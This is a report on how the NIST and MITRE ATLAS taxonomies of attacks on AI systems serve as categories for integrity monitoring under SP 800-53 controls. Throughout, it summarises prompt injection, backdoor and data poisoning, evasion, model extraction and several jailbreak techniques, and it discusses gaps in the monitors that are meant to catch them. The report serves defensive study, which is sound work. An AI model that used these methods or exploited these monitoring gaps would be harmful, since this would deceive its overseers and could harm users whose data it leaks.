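# Taxonomies of attacks on AI systems and their use as detection categories for integrity monitoring

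## Attacks on AI systems and how integrity is monitored

A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems sorts known attacks into named classes, with rules for what belongs in each. Two of the best known come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and from MITRE, a non-profit research organization that works mostly for the US government. They were first meant to provide a shared vocabulary. Security teams have since also used the classes as a list of things to watch for, writing and labeling monitoring rules for each class. A useful set of names for attacks may still be a poor list of things to detect, and judging whether it is takes some knowledge of how AI models are built and how security monitoring works.

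### From training data to a running application

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the output fits the training data. During deployment, the finished model receives new inputs and returns an output for each. A predictive model returns a label, such as "spam", or a number, while a generative model, such as a large language model, returns text or images.

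*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes the larger system that surrounds a model in practice. Developers periodically fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on data from its daily use. The application around the model fetches documents for it to read and connects it to other software. If the model can also take actions, such as browsing the web or running commands, the result is an agent. Many organizations do no training themselves and use a finished model from a supplier, so they cannot inspect any of the training.

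Backdoors, prompt injection and drift recur in the rest of this report, and they arise at different stages. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. It is usually introduced before deployment, when someone tampers with the training data, the parameters or the training code. Prompt injection happens during use, when text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives inside content the model reads, such as a web page or email. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the relation between inputs and correct outputs, or the model's own behavior, and it can happen with or without an attacker.

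### What integrity means

Security practitioners usually sort what they protect into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity means that nobody has altered a system's data, software or behavior without authorization.

If ordinary software and its settings match what the organization approved, the software will probably behave as it did before. This inference is less reliable for AI models. An indirect prompt injection can make a model do what the attacker wants without changing any program file. A backdoor introduced through the training data is already in the approved model file, so comparing that file with the supplier's original will not reveal it.

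This is presumably why Vassilev and colleagues define integrity violations by behavior. For predictive systems, they define a violation as deliberate interference that makes the system misperform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the adversary wants. Their taxonomy therefore excludes failures without an adversary, including plain inaccuracy. In general security practice, by contrast, an unauthorized change counts as an integrity violation even if it was an honest mistake. Ordinary drift fits neither definition well, because it has no attacker behind it and often no file has changed.

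### The controls: SI-4 and SI-7

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is a catalog of safeguards, which NIST calls controls. NIST writes it for US federal agencies, but others may use it voluntarily. It covers threats ranging from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters, so it is much broader than any taxonomy of attacks.

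Controls come in families, and the one that matters here is System and Information Integrity, whose members carry the prefix SI. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, a page from the program that vets cloud services for the federal government, counts 102 controls and enhancements in the family (an enhancement is a numbered addition to a control). Two of the controls carry most of the weight in monitoring:

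- SI-4, system monitoring: watch the system for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorized connections, and analyze what turns up.
- SI-7, software, firmware, and information integrity: use tools that detect unauthorized changes to chosen software, firmware and information, and act when a tool finds one.

A common tool for SI-7 is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If a single byte of the file changes, the fingerprint changes too. An administrator records the hash of a known-good file as a baseline. The system recalculates the hash at startup or on a schedule and raises an alert if the two differ. A model's parameters are stored as a large file, so the method applies directly to AI, within the limits described above.

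SI-4 is deliberately vaguer. Each organization fills in blanks in the text with its own monitoring objectives and methods, so NIST asks for monitoring without specifying what to look for. A taxonomy of attacks is an obvious way to fill those blanks, but there are others. Under enhancement SI-4(24), the organization collects indicators of compromise, the traces left by earlier intrusions. Under SI-4(13), it builds profiles of normal traffic and events and uses them to tune its monitors, which NIST notes can reduce both false alarms and misses. The catalog therefore supports both looking for known attacks and watching for departures from normal activity, and lets the organization choose.

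### From an event to an analyst

In practice, monitoring starts when software logs an event, such as a user logging in, a file changing or an agent calling a tool. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers the logs from many machines in one place and runs detection rules over them. A detection rule is a written condition, and the SIEM raises an alert when a log entry meets it. An analyst then reads the alert and decides whether the event was an attack, a fault or harmless.

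Detection depends on what a system has recorded. If an application keeps no record of the documents its model has read, no rule run on its logs can find an instruction hidden in one of them. Records of a system's own activity are called telemetry, and much of the argument over AI monitoring is about whether the needed telemetry exists.

Each SIEM product has its own query language, which used to make rules hard to share. With Sigma, an open text format, an author writes a rule once and a converter translates it for each product. SigmaHQ, the project that maintains the format, has more than 3,000 rules in its public repository. The five lines below are shortened from a rule by Thomas Patzke in the documentation of Wazuh, which makes an open-source SIEM.

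```yaml
title: Database error in a Python application
tags: [attack.t1190]
logsource: {product: python, category: application}
detection: {keywords: [ProgrammingError, DataError], condition: keywords}
falsepositives: [Application bugs]
```

The third line specifies which logs to search, and the fourth triggers an alert if an entry contains either of two error names. These errors can indicate an attack because an intruder who tries to insert database commands into a web form will often get some of them wrong. Programming mistakes cause the same errors, as noted in the last line.

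The second line uses a taxonomy. T1190 is the number of a technique, "Exploit Public-Facing Application", in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of what attackers do in ordinary computer intrusions. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a method of achieving that aim. The tag gives the analyst a first guess at what an alert means and lets a manager count which techniques have rules and which have none. The rule would fire on exactly the same events without it. A taxonomy can still shape detection indirectly, because people who see that a technique has no rule tend to write one.

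People have begun to write rules for AI systems in the same style. SigmaHQ's list of related projects includes Agent Threat Rules, an open rule format that covers threats to AI agents, such as prompt injection. The project has a tool that exports its rules to Sigma.

### How to score a rule

Every event a rule examines is either part of an attack or harmless, and the rule either fires or stays silent. Three ratios follow from this:

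- True-positive rate = attack events that raise an alert ÷ all attack events
- False-positive rate = harmless events that raise an alert ÷ all harmless events
- Precision = alerts that come from attacks ÷ all alerts

The false-positive rate and precision sound like two versions of the same number, and they can be wildly different. Take an invented case: a system handles a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. A rule with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% looks respectable. It raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%, and an analyst reads about 111 false alarms for every real attack. Bring the false-positive rate down to 0.01% and the false alerts fall to about 100, for a precision of 47%. If p is the share of events that are attacks, then

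precision = (true-positive rate × p) ÷ (true-positive rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)).

When p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is tiny, as it usually is, a detector's usefulness depends almost entirely on its false-positive rate. A detector that scores well on a test set in which half the examples are attacks may be unusable on live traffic.

The ratios also differ in how easily a team can measure them. Analysts see false alarms every day, but a missed attack raises no alert, so nobody counts it unless it is discovered some other way. Most true-positive rates therefore come from staged attacks or collections of old ones, and they measure how well a rule detects attacks that somebody already thought of.

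Coverage, another often-quoted number, is the share of a taxonomy's classes for which a monitor has at least one rule. It doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor catches, because a rule that matches one well-known phrase is enough for prompt injection to count as covered.

### Where the classifications came from

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) contains the early taxonomy that later work most resembles. Its running example of a system under attack is itself a monitor, an intrusion detector that learns from network traffic. The paper classifies attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters training through the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the learner for weaknesses. The second is the type of violation. An integrity attack gets an intrusion classed as normal (a false negative),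 while an availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes useless and its administrators may switch it off. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks, where any success will do. In this scheme, a backdoor is a causative integrity attack. The paper also proposes a detection method, which it labels speculative. After training, the learner is run on a set of known intrusions and close variants, and an unusual number of misses is treated as a sign of tampering. The paper also identifies a problem that persists today. When a learner keeps retraining to follow a changing world, an attacker can shape the change, and a gradual attack of this kind may be hard to detect.

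By 2020, Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses, and 25 reported lacking the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE developed with contributions from 11 other organizations. They built it for security analysts and hoped it would improve monitoring. They copied the layout of ATT&CK so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework, and started with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* reports that the second version, in spring 2021, was renamed ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). NIST approached the subject through research. Its 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial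 Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues), had five authors, four of them from MITRE, and never became final. The first edition of NIST's present taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), followed in January 2024. It surveyed the literature and classified attacks by the type of AI system, the learning method and stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

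### Three ways to organize a monitor

NIST's scheme suggests organizing monitoring by the attacker's goal, ATLAS by the attacker's steps, and SI-7 by the system's own known-good state. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a document, and a company's AI agent reads it and mails a customer list to a stranger. A monitor built around goals looks for signs of the harm, here a loss of privacy through an agent that no longer serves its owner. A monitor built around steps has separate rules for the planted document, the injected instruction and the outgoing mail, and raises an alert if any one of them matches. A monitor built around the known-good state raises an alert, without any model of the attacker, because this agent has never mailed a customer list before.

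## The case for sorting attacks by the attacker's goal

When a company's AI agent mails a customer list to a stranger, the company first wants to know what it has lost. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues likewise groups attacks first by the property of the system that the attacker wants to damage, and then by the means. Goals are attractive as categories because the kinds of damage hardly change, even though the means change every few months. But goals are hard to detect, because a log records what somebody did and seldom why.

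### How NIST classifies an attack

The document contains two taxonomies, one for predictive AI and one for generative AI. Some attacks, such as data poisoning and model extraction, apply to both. The generative taxonomy adds attacks that depend on a model following instructions in ordinary language. Each taxonomy classifies an attack by its stage in the life cycle and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

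The stage is either training or deployment. There are three goals for predictive systems and a fourth for generative ones:

- Availability breakdown: the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. The interference can happen during training, but users usually feel it only after deployment.
- Integrity violation: the attacker makes the system misperform, so that its output serves the attacker's purpose.
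- Privacy compromise: the attacker obtains restricted information, such as the training data, the model's parameters, or documents that a generative model can read. Security practitioners would call much of this a loss of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues keep "privacy" because researchers in the field use it for both.
- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative system, for example to obtain harmful instructions from a chatbot.

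Capabilities are what an attacker can control or access. For predictive systems, the attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm or the inputs that the deployed model receives, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. A sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. The list for generative systems is shorter and adds resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will later read.

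The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete in white-box attacks to almost none in black-box attacks, which go through the normal interface. Gray-box attacks fall in between. This distinction matters mainly for testing defenses, since a defense that survives a fully informed attacker should survive less informed ones. It is of little use for monitoring because a monitor can't observe what an attacker knows.

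### The numbered index

The March 2025 edition was the first to include an index of attacks, according to NIST's announcement. Each class has an identifier that starts with NISTAML. The first two digits after the point give the heading and a third gives the class, so NISTAML.02 is integrity violations and NISTAML.023 is backdoor poisoning. The five headings are availability (.01), integrity (.02), privacy (.03), misuse (.04) and supply chain (.05). The supply chain heading describes a route of attack, through a supplier, rather than a goal.

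The index contains 23 distinct numbered classes, 15 for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, with five in both. The table lists the classes that matter most for integrity and the headings each appears under.

| Attack class | Number | Headings in the index | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .013 | Availability; also integrity for generative AI | Training data |
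| Clean-label poisoning | .012 | Availability, integrity | Training data, but not the labels |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Integrity | Training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | .023 | Integrity; also privacy for generative AI | Training data and later inputs |
| Clean-label backdoor | .021 | Integrity | Training data and later inputs, but not the labels |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 | Availability, integrity, supply chain (one number each) | Model parameters |
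| Evasion | .022 | Integrity | Inputs to the deployed model |
| Black-box evasion | .025 | Integrity | Inputs, with answers to queries as the only guide |
| Prompt injection (direct) | .018 | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | .015 | Availability, integrity, privacy | Documents and pages the model reads |

Poisoning attacks interfere with training. In the predictive half, Vassilev and colleagues use .013 for attacks that degrade the whole model. In an early example, the attacker sent spam stuffed with long runs of words from legitimate email, and a spam filter that trained on those messages began to block legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. The clean-label variants fit situations where an outsider supplies the examples and somebody else labels them. Malware detection is one, because anyone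 can submit a file to a scanning service, which then labels it with antivirus signatures.

A backdoor needs a trigger as well. In the first published backdoor attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs after deployment.

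In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, without interfering with the model's training. The change is often too slight for a person to notice, though a well-known physical example uses stickers on a road sign. A black-box attacker searches for a suitable alteration by trying inputs and observing the model's outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

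Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in who the attacker is. In the direct case (.018), the attacker is the system's main user and types the text. This category includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's restrictions. In the indirect case (.015), the attacker is a third party, and the main user is often the victim. Both work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the older flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that an intruder types into a form.

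### One attack, several goals

Several classes appear more than once in the index because the same technique can serve different goals. Indirect prompt injection is the clearest example. An attacker can plant an instruction for the model to carry out a long, pointless task before answering anyone, which harms availability. The attacker can also have the model summarize a source falsely, which harms integrity, or forward a user's email to the attacker, which harms privacy. Direct prompt injection can serve all three of these goals, as well as misuse.

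Attacks that appear under more than one heading are numbered in two ways. Model poisoning has a separate number for each heading: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain. Prompt injection has the same number, .018, under all four of its headings, so unlike .026, the label .018 on an alert doesn't identify the attacker's goal. A program that inferred the goal from the first two digits would classify every prompt injection as an attack on availability, even one that leaked a customer list.

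Vassilev and colleagues also use two numbers in the body of the document that are missing from the index: .016 for availability attacks through indirect injection, and .017 for the pointless-task trick. The index lists .037, "training data attacks", under privacy, but in the body that number appears beside a passage about poisoned data and poisoned models. The index lists only prompt injection under misuse, although the body describes poisoning a training set so that a secret phrase works as a universal jailbreak. Since June 2025, the document's publication page has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the index, which NIST intends to correct in a later revision.

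A patient human reader can work around all of this. It matters more once people build software that uses the numbers, which NIST has already started to connect to its controls.

### From attack classes to controls

Overlays provide the connection. An overlay is a selection of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system, and NIST is writing a series of optional overlays for AI. NIST says it chose SP 800-53 because these controls serve as a common technical foundation, and notes that the security of an AI system depends heavily on the ordinary infrastructure beneath it.

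For a workshop on January 14, 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of the first overlay, which deals with organizations that use and fine-tune predictive AI. It describes the method in three steps:

1. Map the attack classes and mitigations in the 2025 taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Identify the controls that the organization should already have, because they belong to NIST's baseline for systems of moderate impact.
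3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

In the second step, NIST keeps the baseline controls and tailors them along with the new ones. Five of the 11 controls in the outline's worked examples belong to the moderate baseline. NIST assumes that the ordinary version of each is already running, so the overlay only has to cover what AI adds to it. NIST noted that it might revise this assumption after hearing from the workshop.

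The outline has two use cases. In one, a model reads sensor data from machinery, predicts failures and orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' résumés. Both models are regularly updated with data on what happened afterwards, such as which parts needed repair or which candidates got the job, so an attacker has an ongoing opportunity to poison the training data. Besides the 11 worked examples, NIST lists 48 more controls and enhancements for possible inclusion, including SI-4 and SI-7.

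The method works well for AC-06, least privilege, which NIST links to model poisoning (.011) and data poisoning (.013). The guidance is to consider giving each training pipeline and each service its own identity, and to restrict service accounts to the data sets they need. For the maintenance model, this means that only the training pipeline's account may write to the store of sensor readings. If another account writes to it or tries to, the log records an event that identifies the account, and an ordinary SIEM rule can match that event. The security team gets from an abstract class of attack to a specific log entry in three steps, each of which is easy to explain to an auditor.

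### The entry for SI-04(02)

The entry that bears most directly on monitoring works less well. In the outline NIST pads its control numbers with zeros, so SI-04(02) is the second enhancement of SI-4. The entry has six fields:

- *Control.* System monitoring, with automated tools and mechanisms for real-time analysis.
- *In the moderate baseline?* Yes.
- *Life-cycle phase.* Continuous, where other entries have model training, deployment or maintenance.
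- *Assumptions.* The organization already has monitoring tools that analyze all IT-related activity.
- *Tailoring.* NIST adds explanatory guidance only, and leaves the control's wording and its blanks alone. Monitoring tools should track interactions with all the data sets and algorithms used to develop the model, and all activity around the model after deployment. Automated methods should identify attempts to subvert the model, with poisoning and evasion as the named examples. They should also pick out activity outside the established parameters for the model's responses, because it can mean that somebody is extracting information about the model for use in a later attack. Alerts go to the appropriate staff, according to priorities and thresholds that the organization sets.
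- *Relevant attack number.* NISTAML.031, model extraction.

In a model extraction attack, an attacker sends a model carefully chosen queries and uses the answers to work out its architecture or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. The number .031 fits the part of the guidance about unusual responses, but it is unrelated to poisoning or evasion, which come first in the text and have at least eight numbers of their own. NIST gives no reason for citing only .031. This may be an oversight in an early draft.

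A person who reads the whole entry will probably set up monitoring for all three attacks, but software that reads only the last field won't. Suppose a vendor's product looks up each attack number listed in the overlay and installs prepared rules for that class. For SI-04(02), it would install rules for model extraction, such as an alert when one account sends an unusually large number of queries, or queries that methodically cover the range of possible inputs. It would install no rules for poisoning or evasion. If an analyst later added a poisoning rule under the same control by hand, the product would label its alerts .031, and whoever was on duty would look for a stolen model while the poisoned data stayed in the training set.

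Other entries only partly fill the gap. NIST cites evasion (.022) in four of them, which cover impact analysis of changes, threat modeling by developers, quality metrics, and the reuse of information about earlier threats, but none of the four covers monitoring a running model for evasion. Model poisoning (.026) is better covered, because NIST cites it under SI-03(08), which detects unauthorized commands. The entry for monitoring denial-of-service attacks, SC-05(03), lists only .031, as SI-04(02) does, although the index has a class, energy-latency attacks (.014), for attacks that use queries to harm availability.

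The effect on coverage figures is large. Across all 11 worked entries, NIST cites 10 of the 15 predictive classes, so a dashboard built on the numbers could display coverage of 67%. The three entries that exist to detect attacks in progress, SC-05(03), SI-03(08) and SI-04(02), cite only model extraction and model poisoning, which reduces coverage to 13%. None of the 11 entries cites either backdoor number, .021 or .023. Number .011 appears only in the AC-06 entry, where NIST writes it as "NIST AML.011" with a space, so a program searching for the exact string "NISTAML.011" would miss that class.

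NIST offered these entries to illustrate the level of detail it had in mind, called the list of controls incomplete and asked for corrections. Adding the missing numbers to SI-04(02) would take a minute, but similar mismatches could recur because the guidance and the number are separate fields, filled in by hand, and nothing in the proposed format forces them to agree.

### Where the overlays stand

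NIST plans five volumes:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or in groups |

NIST's schedule has slipped. It first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the drafts of 8605 and 8605A to the period from April to June 2026. It planned to release the other drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. NIST's *News & Updates* lists no overlay draft from May 5 to July 27, 2026. At the start of December, the newest overlay document on the project's page was still the January outline, which followed a concept paper from August 2025.

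The delay matters most for prompt injection, which the index lists only in its generative AI half. The volumes on generative AI and agents would most naturally cover it, but NIST has not yet published worked entries for either. So far, NIST's drafts link attack classes to controls for a maintenance model and a résumé screener, but not for the chatbots and agents that security teams are deploying.

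The project began as COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) and was renamed COSIS on October 20, 2026, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The name changed because an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", though older documents keep their original wording.

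SP 800-53 already used the prefix SI for its integrity family, and 14 of the 48 further controls that NIST proposed in January belong to it. A phrase like "SI controls" in a new federal document can now mean the integrity family or any safeguard for an AI system. The hyphenated form SI-4 still refers only to the control, so software can identify it by the hyphen. Someone searching policy documents for "SI monitoring" may find it harder to tell the two meanings apart.

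The taxonomy is also being revised. On November 9, 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of its successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by December 18. The draft has a separate index for attacks on AI agents, which NIST (2026) describes as its focus. The overlay project still lists the 2025 edition as its source. If the final version of the new edition changes any existing numbers, someone will have to redo the mapping or publish a conversion table.

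### Why start from the goal

Despite these faults, there is a strong argument for the approach, and it begins with how long the categories last. The line that Barreno and colleagues drew in 2006 between integrity and availability attacks still works for a language model that reads email. Techniques have a much shorter life. For jailbreaks alone, Vassilev and colleagues describe prompts that make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, prompts that forbid it to refuse, role-play, text encoded in Base64 or Morse code, synonyms, sensitive words split into pieces, and translation into less common languages. A taxonomy with a class for each of these would need constant additions. A jailbreak through some encoding that nobody has thought of yet already has a place under misuse. (The definitions have proved more durable than the numbers, which date only from 2025.)

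The attacker's goal is also a fair indication of how easy an attack will be to detect. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning aimed at availability usually shows up in standard performance measures such as accuracy, because it damages the model across the board. They describe targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a handful of inputs, as notoriously hard to defend against. Both attacks tamper with training data, so a classification by method alone would group them together. A team that also knows the goal can tell that it may well detect the first attack by tracking accuracy but will almost certainly miss the second. It can then focus on controlling access to the training data, which has some chance of stopping both.

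The attacker's goal also affects how a company should respond once an incident is under way. If an attacker has corrupted a résumé screener's decisions, the company has to find the affected applicants and review them again. If the attacker has extracted applicants' personal data, the company may have to notify them. If the attacker has caused an outage, the company has to restore the service. Lawyers and managers think about incidents in terms of these consequences, so learning that an attacker used a particular form of character substitution wouldn't help them much.

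The index also makes audits easier. In a presentation of the 2025 edition, Vassilev gave several reasons for the index, including that it allows fine-grained references to attacks and mitigations and makes it easier for industry to build products that check compliance. An auditor can pick a number, ask which control addresses it, and ask to see the log that the control produces. Two organizations with no prior contact can answer the same question about .013 and compare their answers. Auditability is probably the scheme's most valuable feature for a large institution that must justify its spending to outsiders. It also suffers most when the numbers in an overlay are wrong, since an auditor who works from the numbers would pass a monitor that ignores poisoning.

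### A goal does not appear in a log

The main objection is that nobody can observe a goal. Suppose one account sends 800 similar résumés to a screening model in an hour, each slightly different from the last. The account's owner may be:

- searching for a wording that gets a weak candidate through (black-box evasion, .025, an integrity attack);
- copying the model (model extraction, .031, privacy);
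- finding out whether a particular person's résumé was in the training data (membership inference, .033, privacy);
- estimating what share of the training data came from some group of people (property inference, .034, privacy);
- trying to slow the service down (energy-latency, .014, availability).

A burst of 800 similar queries in an hour could also come from a recruitment agency uploading a backlog of candidates who all used the same template. The log might be nearly identical in every case. A rule can fire on the burst, but any attack number it attaches is a guess about the sender's intentions.

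Even a correct guess about an attack's immediate goal may miss the attacker's final goal. Vassilev and colleagues point out that model extraction is often a step toward other attacks, since an attacker who has learned a model's parameters can design much stronger ones. The correct label for the queries would then be .031, a privacy attack, even though the attacker ultimately wants to manipulate hiring decisions.

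The problem is deeper for evasion, because its definition depends on the model being wrong. To recognize an evasion attack from its result, a monitor has to determine that the model's answer was wrong, and a monitor that could do this reliably would be a better classifier than the model it watches. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is an unsolved problem. The definition of evasion may therefore be clear and still give a programmer nothing to turn into a test.

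Vassilev and colleagues present the NIST taxonomy as a common language and a starting point for other standards and guides, so NIST would probably reply that it was never meant to be a set of detection rules. NIST could also point to the taxonomy's capability axis, because an attacker's capabilities are far easier to observe than the goal. An organization can log writes to the training data, changes to the parameter file or source code, queries, and edits to documents in its own store. Read this way, the taxonomy gives a monitoring team a short list of places to collect telemetry, and an analyst can work out the goal after an alert, as investigators do with any other intrusion.

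This is a good reply, but it concedes a fair amount. A monitor built on it would sort attacks by what the attacker touches, whereas the index numbers mostly depend on the attacker's goal. When someone replaces a model's parameter file without permission, the log shows one event, which could fall under .011, .026 or .051 depending on the intruder's purpose and route. The rule should record the event, attach every class that could explain it, and leave the analyst to narrow the list. Query access helps least, because every customer has it. Knowing that attackers use queries gives a team a reason to log them, but doesn't help it distinguish the copyist from the recruitment agency.

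NIST's guidance for SI-04(02) calls for alerts on activity outside the established parameters for the model's responses. A security team can check for such activity without knowing the goal behind it, if the team has first recorded how the model normally responds.

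## The case for sorting attacks by the attacker's steps

MITRE's ATLAS classifies what attackers do at each stage of an attack, so a monitor can use its categories without knowing the attacker's goal. When a company's AI agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the logs may well record that the agent read an outside document, searched the customer database and sent an email, but not that somebody wanted a privacy compromise. ATLAS has a name for each of these actions, and in principle a detection rule can match any of them.

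### What ATLAS contains

The catalog has four main kinds of entry. Tactics and techniques work as they do in ATT&CK, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation is a safeguard against particular techniques. A case study describes one attack, or one exercise by researchers, as a sequence of techniques.

Version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defense evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. They roughly follow an intruder from choosing a target to doing the damage, though real attacks skip and repeat stages. The other two exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers gaining access to the model, from sending it questions through a public service to knowing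 its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparing the attack on the model, for example by training a proxy model to practice on, poisoning the target or crafting inputs to fool it.

In these terms, the customer-list incident starts with LLM Prompt Injection, continues with Data from AI Services and ends with Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the release notes for ATLAS, list the last two among the new techniques about AI agents added in September 2025. MITRE worked on this subject with the security company Zenity.

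The catalog has grown quickly since then. The September counts below are from MITRE. The November counts are from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites the official changelog. The May counts are from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a page for security analysts and detection engineers.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
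|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 57 |

MITRE now publishes monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026) in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. They credit 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, with contributing to the latest round of work.

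Frequent releases keep ATLAS current, but they create work for anyone who stores its labels. MITRE called the staging tactic ML Attack Staging in April 2025 and AI Attack Staging in the July 2026 data, although its number, AML.TA0001, stayed the same. ATT&CK changes on its own schedule. In April 2026, version 19 split its defense evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), while the July ATLAS data still had the single tactic. A program that joins the two catalogs should match on numbers rather than names and record the release each label came from.

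### Maturity levels

Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which MITRE defines by the evidence behind it:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack by people playing the attacker) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

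Teams can filter techniques by level on the ATLAS website. A team with time to write only ten new rules can reasonably start with techniques attackers have already used and leave those shown only in the laboratory for later.

The levels don't show which techniques are most worth monitoring, though. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is Realized, but it often consists of downloading a public model from someone else's website, which the target can't see. The top level also excludes attacks that nobody has discovered, so a well-hidden backdoor may stay at Feasible or Demonstrated.

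### Where backdoors and prompt injection go

An ATLAS technique can appear under several tactics, just as an attack class can appear under several of NIST's headings. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a MITRE guide to choosing security controls, reproduced the whole ATLAS matrix. The table shows that version's placements beside NIST's.

| Attack | ATLAS technique | ATLAS tactics, April 2025 | Headings in NIST's index |
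|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Backdoor ML Model (AML.T0018) | Persistence, ML Attack Staging | Integrity; also privacy for generative AI (.023) |
| Data poisoning | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Resource Development, Persistence | Availability; also integrity for generative AI (.013) |
| Direct prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse (.018) |
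| Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Availability, integrity, privacy (.015) |
| Jailbreak | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Part of direct prompt injection (.018) |

NIST classifies a backdoor by the harm it does. ATLAS lists it under two steps of an attack, preparing for the main attack and keeping a lasting foothold once the backdoor is in place. The ATLAS entry is more useful to a monitoring team because the two steps suggest two places to look, the training process and the deployed model.

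For prompt injection, the ATLAS label is about as ambiguous as NIST's. An alert marked AML.T0051 could concern an attacker's first entry or an attempt to gain more permissions in a system the attacker already uses. An analyst can often tell which from neighboring events, such as whether the session had already called a tool, but the attacker's purpose is much harder to determine from a log.

ATLAS gives direct and indirect prompt injection the same technique number but separate sub-techniques. Rule authors are better off using the sub-techniques, because a monitor needs the user's messages to catch direct injection and a record of what the model has read to catch indirect injection.

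### From a technique to a rule

A technique's description tells an analyst what an attacker does, and a rule needs to know what the log will contain. ATT&CK for years covered the distance with a paragraph of advice on each technique. In October 2025 MITRE replaced the advice with linked records, which MITRE's *Detections, Data Sources, and STIX* describes. They lead from a technique to a log as follows:

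1. Each technique has its own detection strategy, a general approach to spotting it.
2. The strategy refers to analytics, usually between one and three, with one for each platform, such as Windows or Linux.
3. Each analytic lists its log sources by name and channel. MITRE's example has channel 1 of Sysmon, where Windows records the start of each new program, and the SYSCALL channel of auditd, which records requests to the Linux kernel.
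4. Each log source belongs to a data component, the general kind of event involved, such as "process creation".

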